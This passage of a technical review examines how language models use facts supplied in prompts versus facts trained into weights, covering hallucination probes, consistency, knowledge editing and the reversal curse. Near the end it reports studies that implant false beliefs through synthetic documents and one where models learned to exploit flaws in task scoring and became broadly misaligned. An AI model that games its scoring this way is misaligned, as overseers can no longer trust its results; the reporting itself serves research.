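If a model's internal state differs when it hallucinates, software might use the difference to catch errors as they happen. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, trained small classifiers called probes on the internal states of Llama-2-13B. The simplest probe takes the list of numbers h at a written token and calculates

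probability of hallucination = σ(w · h + b)

where training sets w and b, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The model had written summaries, conversation replies and restaurant descriptions, and human annotators had marked the unsupported words.

The probes were better than an expert annotator at identifying texts that contained a hallucination. But they transferred poorly between tasks, and from errors people had created to errors the model made itself. They also reached 95% of their best performance by layer 4 of 40, well before the middle-to-late layers where Chen and colleagues, studying other models, found the largest effect of evidence. A probe may therefore learn which kinds of words tend to be wrong in a particular task, rather than detect that the model has failed to copy a fact. This would explain the poor transfer.

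Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, separate linking words, which hold a sentence together, from substantive words, which carry information from the source, much like the distinction between form and value. To see what each word depends on, they work backwards through the network and divide that word's score among the earlier tokens. Linking words depend mostly on earlier words in the same sentence, while substantive words also depend on the source.

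In hallucinated passages, the substantive words behaved more like linking words, depending more on what the model had already written and less on the source. In Lind's case, the model would choose her employer much as it chooses "at", from whatever usually fits the sentence so far. This seems a good description of how a fluent but wrong value arises, though the model could also depend more on earlier words because the source had lost its influence for some other reason.

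Their detector finds the parts of the source and the answer that most influenced each passage, then has a small language model compare them with the passage. On RAGTruth it reached an F1 of 76.6 for Llama-7B and 81.8 for Llama-13B, three to six points above the best alternative they tested. This only weakly supports their account of the cause, because the small model had already learned to judge whether two texts agree. The detector also improved when it received more passages, up to 15, so ordinary text comparison may explain much of its performance.

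The same problem affects ReDeEP, the detector that Sun and colleagues built from their two scores. They report the probability that it scores a random hallucinated answer higher than a random truthful one; guessing would give 0.5. On RAGTruth, the better of its two versions reached 0.75 for Llama-2-7B, 0.82 for Llama-2-13B and 0.75 for Llama-3-8B. RAGAS, which has another language model check the answer against the source, reached 0.73 for Llama-2-7B without using that model's internal state.

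The measure of memory, the Parametric Knowledge Score, added little to some of these results. In the version that scores individual tokens, the External Context Score alone reached 0.72 for Llama-2-7B, and adding the Parametric Knowledge Score raised this by only 0.01. In the version that compares whole passages, adding it raised the figure for the 13B model from 0.72 to 0.82. To score tokens, ReDeEP used ten feed-forward layers in Llama-2-7B but 30 of the 32 in Llama-3-8B, which fits poorly with the idea that a few late layers cause the problem.

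Later tests of ReDeEP by other researchers have had mixed results. *InterpDetect* (2025) builds another detector on the same two scores. But according to *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025), a plain classifier trained on internal states does as well as ReDeEP on RAGTruth. The paper also notes that ReDeEP assumes attention shows which information the model uses. Results on a new RAG benchmark in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) suggest that the 13B model's Parametric Knowledge Score is less informative for text written by other models. Long documents are also a practical problem because ReDeEP stores the attention weights between all pairs of tokens, so doubling the length takes four times the memory.

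### Recognising a name without knowing the answer

If the record doesn't say where Lind took her doctorate, the model should decline to answer. Whether it does may depend partly on whether it recognises her name. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied this in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. It used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the stream down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features correspond to recognisable concepts.

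The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. In the middle layers, some features were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones, across all four categories. One feature for unknown names responded to the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and to an invented Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine".

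To test whether these features affect the answer, Ferrando and colleagues added them to the stream artificially:

new stream = old stream + α × feature direction

In the smaller Gemma model, adding the unknown-name feature made the model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could also make it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but in one case it led the model to invent an answer about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown. The additions were about twice the size of the stream, so they show what the features can do rather than how strongly they normally act.

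The features also changed how the model retrieved facts. When a name is familiar, certain attention heads attend to it strongly and bring facts about it to the end of the prompt. Adding the unknown-name feature reduced this attention even for familiar names, and adding the known-name feature increased it. Recognising a name therefore seems to affect both whether the model answers and how well it retrieves the answer.

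Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have a related mechanism in which declining is the default. Features that promote "I can't answer" are active for ordinary requests, and features for familiar names and answers suppress them. The model declined to say which sport an unknown person, Michael Batkin, plays. Strengthening the features for familiar names and answers made it name a seemingly random sport.

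The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. Some of the features for familiar names and answers were weakly active, and suppressing them made the model decline instead, though again the changes had to be much larger than the features' normal activity. Strengthening the unknown-name features wasn't enough to make the model decline a question about Michael Jordan, so other parts of the network must be involved.

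It is unclear how far these accounts apply to larger models. Ferrando and colleagues found weaker effects in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama than in the smallest model. None of the open models in the experiments on supplied facts had more than 13 billion parameters, and Kochelka and colleagues found that large models make far fewer errors with such facts than the smallest ones. The remaining errors in large models may have different causes.

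The work on familiar names also used questions without documents. A record full of details about Lind might make her seem familiar enough to the model to suppress "I don't know", even if the record omits her doctorate. That would help explain why Joren and colleagues saw models abstain less when given documents, even ones that didn't contain the answer. Testing this would require tracking these features while a model reads about an unfamiliar person and then answers a question the text doesn't answer.

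## Why is the same supplied fact used correctly in one answer and wrongly in another?

Suppose the prompt includes a record that correctly lists Tartu as Lind's place of work, and several people ask a model where she works. Most get "Tartu", but a few get "Uppsala". The record and the model's memory are the same each time, so a conflict between them can't fully explain the different answers. The supplied value may be only slightly more probable than the alternatives, in which case random sampling, a reworded question or a longer prompt can change the answer.

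### Measuring consistency

A model is consistent if it gives the same value whenever nothing relevant has changed. To measure this, researchers repeat a prompt, reword the question or move the fact within the prompt, and count how often the value changes. One common score is the share of answer pairs that agree. If a model answers "Tartu" eight times and "Uppsala" twice, there are 45 pairs, of which 28 agree on Tartu and 1 on Uppsala:

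consistency = (28 + 1) / 45 ≈ 64%

A model that wrongly answers "Uppsala" all ten times scores 100% for consistency, so a high consistency score means little if the answers are inaccurate. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) calls such repeated errors "stubborn hallucinations".

Another method compares how often a system succeeds in at least one run with how often it succeeds in every run. Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, put 739 questions ten times each to an Adobe system that answers questions about product documentation. The model in this system controls what to search for and how often. The system found the right page in at least one run for 69.4% of the questions and in all ten runs for 50.9%, with a single-run average of 61.5%. If every question had a 61.5% chance of success in each run, fewer than 1% would have succeeded in all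 ten. So most questions nearly always succeed or nearly always fail, and the variation comes from the 18.5% that succeeded in some runs but not others.

Those figures concern the search, but answers can also differ after the same search. About 24% of all pairs of runs (8,092) gave different answers. In 1,454 of these pairs, the two runs had searched in the same way or not at all. Most of the 1,454 differed only in completeness or were hard to classify, but in 185 the answers contradicted each other. In one pair, at least one answer must be wrong, because one said that a certain type of test environment could not be reset and the other said that it could, with caution.

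### Random choice

The software that picks each word usually has a setting called temperature, T. It turns the model's score s for each word into a probability:

probability of word i = exp(sᵢ/T) / sum of exp(sⱼ/T) over all words

At a temperature of T = 1, the software samples from the model's own probabilities. Suppose these are 75% for "Tartu", 20% for "Uppsala" and 5% for a third university. At T = 0.5 they become about 93%, 7% and less than 1%, and at T = 0 the software always picks "Tartu". But if "Uppsala" has the highest probability, the answer at T = 0 is wrong every time.

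Temperature has a modest effect on average scores. In *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), most models' scores varied by no more than 0.01 to 0.02 across temperatures from 0 to 1. The exception was Falcon-7B, an older small model, which fell from 0.60 to 0.47 on one dataset. These scores measure similarity to a reference answer, so a single factual error, such as naming the wrong university, might hardly affect the score of a long answer.

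Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, generated documents from a database so that software could check the answers exactly. For six large open-weight models reading 32,000 tokens of documents, accuracy varied by 1.3 to 3.6 points across four temperatures. A temperature of 0 was the most accurate setting in only about 60% of cases. Individual answers may vary more than overall accuracy does, because accuracy stays the same when one answer becomes wrong and another becomes right.

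A model's answers vary less between runs on simple details than on interpretations. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), a DeepSeek model answered the same 44 questions about one scientific paper eight times. The average similarity between two runs was 0.63 to 0.70 overall, but 0.92 for factual questions such as the publication reference.

Even at temperature 0, repeated answers can differ. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. A computer rounds after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Servers process several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order of the additions. Other users' requests can therefore slightly change the scores of words in Lind's description.

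The company sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. They first diverged at his birthplace, which 992 gave as Queens and 8 as New York City. Both are true. Rounding can only change the choice between words that are almost equally likely, but every later word depends on that choice. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, rounding differences in the first few tokens can change a reasoning model's line of reasoning and its answer. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) measured the effect by rerunning small models on 6,596 versions of school maths questions. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of the results changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

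### The wording of the question

Rewording a question has a larger effect than rounding. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) separates its effect on the search from its effect on the writing. A small Llama model answered several rewordings of each question at T = 0, and another language model judged whether pairs of answers gave the same information. In one condition, the system searched separately for each rewording. In the other, every rewording came with the same documents:

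| Questions | Answers consistent, separate searches | Answers consistent, same documents |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.8% | 88.5% |
| HotpotQA | 62.5% | 71.9% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 65.5% | 76.4% |
| MuSiQue | 48.2% | 69.7% |

Much of the inconsistency therefore came from the search. But even with the same documents and no random choice, 12% to 30% of the pairs disagreed. Some of those answers were probably guesses, because nobody ensured that the documents contained the answer.

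Spelling errors in a question can also make answers less accurate. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that search only when the model seems to need it. With QwQ-32B, accuracy on a set of multi-step questions fell from 63.4% to 50.6% when the questions contained spelling errors. The errors were severe ("Who is ght childer ar the directer of filme ..."), and they affected the search as well as the answer. But rewordings written by people also changed the decision whether to search in up to 55% of cases.

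A single wording is a poor test of whether a model can use a fact. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, found that about ten rewordings were usually enough to tell errors that persist from errors that some rewording corrects. They tested two small models without documents, so their results concern memory rather than supplied facts. They found that 62% of the wrong answers became correct under at least one change of wording, instruction or temperature, and take this as a sign that the model has the knowledge but applies it inconsistently. This may overstate what the models know, because the typical question of this kind was answered correctly in only 13% to 17% of the rewordings, and with so many attempts some correct answers could be luck.

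### Position and length

In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question with a set of passages, only one of which contained the answer, and moved that passage around. With 20 passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo was right about 76% of the time when the answer came first and 54% when it was in the middle, slightly below the 56% it scored with no passages. The effect became known as "lost in the middle", after the paper's title.

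Models can now take in much longer prompts, but they still make more errors as the prompt grows. In Roig's March 2026 test, GLM 4.5, one of the most accurate models, scored 97% with 32,000 tokens of documents and 87% with 128,000. Qwen3 Coder, the largest Qwen model in the test, fell from 90% at 32,000 tokens to 71% at 200,000. DeepSeek V3.1 declined less steeply and still scored 90% at 128,000. These scores also include questions that span several documents and questions with no answer, so only some of the errors involve a single supplied fact. Roig varied the length of the prompt but not the position of the facts, so the test doesn't show whether these models still use facts in the middle of a prompt less reliably.

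Part of the difficulty with length may come from how attention works. A head's weights always add up to 1, so every extra token competes for a share. Suppose "Tartu" has an attention score of 10 and each of n other tokens has a score of 0. Its weight is then

weight of "Tartu" = e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + n)

The right token receives 41% of the attention when there are 32,000 other tokens and 15% when there are 128,000. Real attention heads can compensate by scoring the right token higher, but its share falls further if some of the other tokens also look relevant.

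### Similar passages and swapped attributes

The content of the extra text affects accuracy, as does its length. Florin Cuconasu and colleagues reported in 2024 that passages on the right topic that lacked the answer lowered accuracy, while random passages could raise it.

*MEMGUARD* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines errors in systems that store facts from earlier conversations with a user. Such a system might hold the notes "User prefers Python" and "User's team uses Java at work", and answer "Java" when asked which language the user prefers. In 55.6% of the errors where the conversation had contained the right answer, a different kind of note displaced the correct one. But often the correct note ranked too low in the search to reach the prompt, so not all of these errors are failures to use a supplied fact.

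The confusion can also happen within one sentence. If the source says that Marta Lind works in Tartu and Erik Holm in Bergen, the model has to keep track of which city belongs to whom. Researchers call this binding. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt showed in 2023 how some language models do it for short lists. The model adds a kind of tag to the internal representation of each name and each attribute:

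- Lind: information about Lind + name tag 1
- Tartu: information about Tartu + attribute tag 1
- Holm: information about Holm + name tag 2
- Bergen: information about Bergen + attribute tag 2

When asked about Lind, the model retrieves the attribute whose tag matches hers. Feng and Steinhardt tested this by swapping the tags inside the network, and the model then assigned each person the other's attribute. They also found that the model distinguishes similar tags less reliably.

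Models bind attributes to entities less reliably in longer lists. Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger studied nine models in 2025 and found that the models locate an attribute partly by its place in the list, which becomes imprecise in the middle. The models compensate by also using the content of the matching word and a more direct pointer to the answer. This imprecision could plausibly explain why facts in the middle of a long prompt get lost, and why a model might swap the employers of two people in a crowded paragraph. Most of these experiments used simple, artificial sentences, and they don't show how often binding fails in real documents.

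Dates cause similar errors. In one example from Ha and colleagues, the notes are "Lived in NYC in 2021" and "Moved to Austin in 2023", but the model's answer is that the user lives in New York. Swaps are hard to notice because the wrong value does appear in the source, with a different name or date.

### Facts that need combining

Some answers have to be worked out from the source because it doesn't state them. Lind's record gives her birth year as 1974 and the year of her prize as 2016, but stating her age when she won requires subtraction, and the result is 41 or 42 depending on her birthday. *PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a reasoning error as having the necessary facts but failing to combine them. It found that the rate of these errors varied widely across 24 models, and that asking for step-by-step explanations didn't consistently help.

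The rewording experiment also suggests this. When every wording of a question came with the same documents, answers were 88.5% consistent on TriviaQA, where most questions need one fact, but only 70% to 76% consistent on the other three sets, which are built around questions that link several facts. Missing documents could explain some of the gap, since a search is more likely to miss one of two facts than to miss a single fact. The gap is still one reason to be careful with the near-perfect results of Kochelka and colleagues, whose models only had to restate each fact.

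### Tracing each part of an answer

When an answer relies on several facts, a single score can't show which one went wrong. Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, therefore split each question into facets, which are smaller questions that each need one fact. One question asks which Oklahoma player in the 1951 Sugar Bowl, an American football game, went on to win the Heisman Trophy. Its facets ask who played for Oklahoma and whether Billy Vessels won the trophy. The system retrieves five passages for each facet, and another model scores how well each passage supports the answer:

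grounding score = P(passage entails answer) − P(passage contradicts answer)

Elchafei and colleagues had three models answer every facet under three conditions: from retrieved passages only, from the passages and memory, and from memory only. They call evidence "overridden" if the search found relevant passages and the model failed with the passages alone but succeeded when it could use its memory. They gave this label to 28.4% of 11,007 medical facets and 42.3% of 24,039 facets from HotpotQA. By their count, the search was at fault for 7.0% of the medical facets and 5.8% of the HotpotQA facets. They conclude that models fail to use evidence far more often than the search fails to find it.

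That conclusion is doubtful. If the passages are on topic but lack the answer, a model that rightly declines and then answers from memory shows the same pattern without having ignored anything. All three models also used the same search, so the rate of search failures shouldn't depend on the model. Yet the share of medical facets labeled as failed searches ranges from 0.1% for Llama-3-8B to 20.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The labels therefore seem to reflect, at least partly, how readily each model answers or declines. The method would be more convincing if people had first confirmed that each passage contained the answer.

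Tracing an answer to its evidence can also show that only part of a statement is supported. Ha and colleagues call it context overextension when a model turns a partial fact into a specific one. In their example, the stored note is only that the user manages a chronic condition, but when asked what medication the user takes, the model answers "metformin daily". Likewise, if the only fact in Lind's record is that she won a prize in 2016, the model might name the prize. The source doesn't contain that detail, so the model should abstain, but the supported part of the answer makes the invented part more believable.

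### Errors in long answers

Even a small error rate adds up over a long text. If a model gets each fact right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that an answer with 20 facts is entirely right is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

At 99% per fact the chance is 82%. To make 95% of such answers entirely right, the model would need about 99.7% per fact.

But errors in the same answer are rarely independent. If a model confuses Lind with another scientist, it may get her employer, birthplace and prize wrong together. Suppose every fact were wrong in 5% of answers and every fact were right in the rest. Accuracy per fact would still be 95%, but 95% of the answers would be entirely right, not the 36% expected if errors were independent. The same accuracy per fact could also come from exactly one error in every answer, and then no answer would be entirely right. A user therefore can't work out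 from accuracy per fact alone how many answers are safe to publish.

An early error can also cause later ones, because the model reads its own text as it continues. Once it has written "Uppsala University", the words "in Sweden" become likely, even though the record places Lind's employer in Tartu. Kim and colleagues call this snowballing, in which a model elaborates on a false statement to keep the text coherent.

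Muru Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2023, partly with a task whose prompt contained all the facts. They listed flights between cities and asked whether a series of flights connected two of the cities. The models often began with a wrong "yes" and then justified it with a flight that wasn't on the list. Across this and two other tasks, GPT-4 recognised 87% of its own false justifications when asked about them separately, and ChatGPT recognised 67%. So in many cases the models could have avoided the false statement if they hadn't already committed to an answer.

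Suppose a model gets each fact right 97% of the time until its first error, and 80% of the time after that. Over 20 facts, its average accuracy is about 93%. If errors were independent, 23% of answers would be entirely right at that accuracy, but in this example 54% are. The answers with errors contain about three each on average.

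## Are facts trained into a model used more consistently than facts in the prompt?

Long prompts and distracting passages would matter less if the fact were already in the model's weights. A company could train the model on "Marta Lind works at the University of Tartu" and leave her record out of the prompt. Besides repeating that sentence, the model would have to name Lind when someone asks which hydrologist works at Tartu, and answer "Estonia" when someone asks which country she works in.

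On most tests, models use trained facts less flexibly than facts in the prompt, though the gap depends on the training method. The simplest method is to fine-tune a model on sentences that state the fact, much as KILM did with Wikipedia's short descriptions. Knowledge editing instead calculates a change to selected weights. Synthetic-document training fine-tunes the model on thousands of generated news articles, textbook passages and other texts that treat the fact as true. This last method comes closest to matching the flexibility of facts in the prompt, but it needs far more text.

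### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact came in 30 wordings but always in the same order, with the name first for some facts and the description first for others. They then asked about each fact in both orders:

| Order in training | Correct when asked in the same order | Correct when asked in reverse |
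|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is partly due to strict scoring, since a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. The zeros are more serious because, when given a description, the model assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one, so it hadn't learned the reverse even weakly. The training data also included other facts in both orders, which could have taught the model that such statements can be reversed, but this didn't help. Models easily reversed the fact when it was in the prompt.

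Real facts show a similar gap. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given those parents, it named the child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not her son when given her name. This evidence is weaker because outsiders can't see GPT-4's training text, and the model may avoid questions about private people. However, Llama models without assistant training had the same gap.

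Next-token prediction is a likely cause. Training on "Marta Lind works at the University of Tartu" makes "Tartu" more probable after Lind's name, but the model never has to predict "Lind" after "Tartu". *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this explanation. GLM, which learns by filling in blanks, answered about 80% of reversed questions correctly, while Llama answered none. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on both normal and reversed text. They kept names intact, so Lind's sentence would become "University of Tartu the at works Marta Lind". These models did far better on reversals. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a 1-billion-parameter model's success rate on reversals from near zero to 50% by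 changing only the fine-tuning data.

These remedies may only give the model a second fact. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found that reversals worked only if training had made the model predict the name in question. The internal representations also looked more like two separate entries than one fact usable in both directions. If so, a model could correctly state where Lind works and still name the wrong hydrologist at Tartu.

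### Editing a fact directly

Knowledge editing treats a feed-forward layer as a lookup table. The layer's weights W turn a key k, which represents "Marta Lind", into a value that makes some employer likely. To replace that value with v, which stands for Tartu, an editor can calculate

new W = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (k · k)

With the new weights, the key k produces exactly v. As in Kaplan and colleagues' account of interference, the change affects other names only to the extent that their keys overlap with k. That protects other facts, but a question starting from "Tartu" may also be unaffected by the edit. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which edits changed a fact in one direction but not the other. ROME, an editing method, uses a more careful version of this calculation, and MEMIT extends it to many facts at once.

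*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, which tests what else changes in a model after a fact is edited. If Lind's employer is changed, the model should also update the country she works in and the employer of whoever won her 2016 prize. It should give the new employer when asked about her under another version of her name, and her birthplace should stay the same. Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that the model could state when asked directly, and only test questions whose original answers it had known.

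The editing methods ROME, MEMIT and MEND averaged 38% to 66% across models and sets of facts. They nearly always passed the test that used another name for the same person, but the edited GPT-2 got only 14% to 39% of two-step questions right, depending on the method and type of question. The edits also damaged related facts. When asked for details that the edit shouldn't have affected, such as a birthplace, the edited GPT-2 was right only 34% to 39% of the time.

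Cohen and colleagues compared these methods with a prompt that began "Imagine that" and stated the new fact. On a random set of Wikidata facts, the prompt averaged 82.5% with LLaMA-7B, while ROME averaged 48.7%. With the larger GPT-NeoX, the figures were 81.0% and 58.3%. In a sample of LLaMA's failures, the model gave a wrong or unrelated answer in 34.5% of cases after ROME and 18% with the prompt. Most of its failures with the prompt were abstentions.

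One reason edits fail on two-step questions may be that they change a single layer. To say where the winner of the 2016 prize works, the network first has to identify Lind. If it identifies her only after the edited layer, it doesn't use that layer to look up her new employer. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) spread ROME's edits over several layers, which raised accuracy on two-step questions by 15.5 points, but only to about 32%.

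Putting a fact in the prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will use it consistently either. In *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026), older GPT-2 and Llama 2 models could usually state a new fact whether it was edited into the model or given in the prompt, but in both cases they did much worse on questions that required several steps.

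### The same facts in the prompt and in training

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents with putting the same documents in its prompt. On the celebrity facts from the reversal experiment, the model answered nearly every reversed question correctly when the documents were in its prompt, but got nearly every one wrong after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model always chose names it had learned to produce during training, regardless of the question.

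The gap was smaller when the facts were part of a larger body of knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues built one from 110 categories of animals and objects, replacing the real words with invented ones. The model might read that "gruds" are "abmes" and that abmes are "rony", and then have to work out that gruds are rony. Putting the facts in the prompt still worked better than fine-tuning for reversals and for deductions like this one. But fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversals, perhaps because related sentences gave the model another way to reach the answer. When the documents gave only one fact about a category, the prompt hardly helped.

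They then had a model write rephrasings, reversals and consequences of the facts, and added these to the fine-tuning data. This closed the gap, and in many cases the fine-tuned model did better than the model given the facts in its prompt. But the added text often states the answers to the test questions, so the result doesn't show that the model got better at inferring them. In the Lind example, the training text would need to mention Estonia as well as Tartu.

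In a more recent common test, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026, *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*) taught small Qwen3 models invented facts, such as that the metal Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. Some questions asked for the fact, and others required the model to use it, such as whether a Zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen. Under the strict score, an answer had to reach the right conclusion. Under the lenient score, merely stating the fact also counted, so the difference shows how often the model could recite a fact but not use it.

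They compared training on one repeated statement with training on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences. They also taught a model twenty facts in a row and then tested it on the first nineteen:

| Training text for each fact | Lenient minus strict score, after one fact | Strict score on earlier facts, after twenty |
|---|---|---|
| One statement, repeated | 26–28 points | 1% |
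| 24 varied examples | 3–4 points | 46% |

The original model scored 91% on the lenient measure with the fact in its prompt and 4% without it. On questions that required applying a fact or combining it with other knowledge, it scored 83% on the strict measure when a separate set of invented facts was in the prompt. After twenty rounds of training on varied examples, the model scored about 46% on the same kinds of question about the trained facts. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because the facts differ.

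Repeating the statement for eight times as many steps didn't improve the model's use of the fact. Training on 24 different rewordings and simple questions cut the gap from 27.4 points to 5.4, even though these examples contained no consequences of the fact. But repeating one sentence also changed the weights more than training on varied examples did, so the advantage of varied training in remembering earlier facts may come partly from smaller weight changes.

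How well the model remembered a fact depended mainly on how it learned later ones. After learning ten more facts, it still answered 44% to 48% of questions about the original fact correctly if the later training was varied, and 8% to 9% if it was repetitive. The wording used for the original fact made no clear difference.

Even when the model could no longer use a fact at all, the statement of that fact typically kept 69% of the log probability it had gained in training. In 69% of the wrong answers, the model gave content from a fact it had learned later. So a model that learns people's employers one after another might, when asked about Lind, name the employer of someone added last week, even though it retains some trace of the correct answer, Tartu.

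### Facts stored under one phrasing

A model may have learned a fact and still fail to produce it because of how a request ends. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small open model, on the capitals of invented countries. One copy first saw a set of capitals only as statements, and the other saw the same set in five formats, including questions and entries like "Capital of A: B". Both then learned 1,000 new capitals, written only as statements. The test asked for these new capitals:

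| Request | First trained on statements only | First trained on five formats |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is" | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| "The capital of X:" | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| "- Capital of X:" | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| "X's capital is" | 3.9% | 16.5% |

Both copies were trained identically on the new capitals, so the difference must come from the earlier training. That training helped even when every capital in it was wrong, which suggests that the model had learned how to respond to a kind of request rather than any useful geography. Training four times as long on the new statements did not improve performance on the list format.

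To check that the facts were in the weights, Jang and colleagues took the model's internal state just before it answered a list request and replaced it with the state from "The capital of X is". Accuracy in the copy trained only on statements rose from 0% to 96.3%, while a random state of the same size had no effect. The model had stored the capitals but didn't retrieve them when given a list request.

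By analogy, a model trained on prose about Lind might introduce her correctly in an article but get the "Employer:" line of a profile wrong. Complete failures like those in the table are less likely in a commercial assistant, which has been trained on many formats, and the largest model in these experiments had about 1.5 billion parameters. But the possessive request remained difficult after training on five formats, so training on varied formats doesn't guarantee that a model can use a fact in all of them.

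How well a model applies a fact implied by its training also depends on what it knew before that training. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, taught models arbitrary labels that followed a hidden rule. For example, the label might be "crab" for every European place, such as Paris, and "zebra" for every Asian place, such as Tokyo. They tested whether the model would call Munich a crab. Across 70 kinds of fact and eleven models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, success correlated strongly with how easily a linear classifier could read the underlying fact, such as the continent, from the model's internal state before fine-tuning. The correlation was 0.87 to 0.92 within each model, and 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for how well the model could recall the fact and for other factors.

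So a model may recite two facts equally well, but only one of them may help it learn something new. Even perfect training on Lind's employer might not let the model infer her country if it stores Tartu's location less accessibly. This is an extrapolation, because Mehri and Schütze tested arbitrary labels and didn't change how the models stored facts.

### Training on synthetic documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared fine-tuning on synthetic documents with prompting and knowledge editing, using 24 false facts that ranged from plausible news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For each fact, they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts. The prompt was the most effective of 20 that Claude wrote to persuade the model, and the editing method was AlphaEdit, a newer relative of ROME.

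One false fact was that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. The researchers gave the model tasks that didn't mention the fact, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Both the prompt and the documents usually led the model to use the false temperature, and both worked for most other facts except the most absurd. AlphaEdit did poorly, but it needs short statements about a subject, and each fact came with a story of several paragraphs. It might do better with a fact as simple as Lind's employer.

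Prompting and document training differed mainly when the model was challenged. The researchers either told the model that its training had included something false or had another model argue against the fact for four turns. The model often gave up a fact supplied in the prompt but usually kept one learned from documents, again except for the most absurd claims. This persistence is useful when the fact is right and a user disputes it, but if Lind's record has the wrong birth year, it makes the error harder to correct.

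Varied text mattered here too. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but changed how many different instructions they used to generate them. More variety made little difference to the model's answers to direct questions but greatly improved its use of the fact in indirect ones. It hardly mattered whether the documents cited real institutions, invented ones or none. The model typically needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, before it adopted a fact. Generating the full set cost about $80, a lot compared with adding one sentence to a prompt.

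Even training on a large amount of text may fail to override older associations. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, used synthetic documents to teach models that exploiting flaws in a task's scoring is acceptable. The aim was to keep the models from becoming broadly misaligned if they later learned to exploit such flaws. The models then spoke favourably of the practice, but still became broadly misaligned when they learned it. The documents taught an attitude more than a fact, but this is another case in which models could state what they had learned without it having the expected effects.

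Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, combined training and prompting. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about false facts, putting each fact in a special tag before the document about it. They then tested the model on new facts that appeared only in the tag. On simple questions, the "belief rate" rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

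An answer counted only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. The original model often used the fact but cited the prompt, so the 9% greatly understates how often it followed the prompt. In grounded generation, naming the source is usually desirable. A more useful comparison is with models trained on documents about each fact separately. For most kinds of fact, the trained model used new facts to answer indirect questions nearly as often as those models did, but it abandoned the facts more easily when a user pushed back.

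### New facts in unrelated answers

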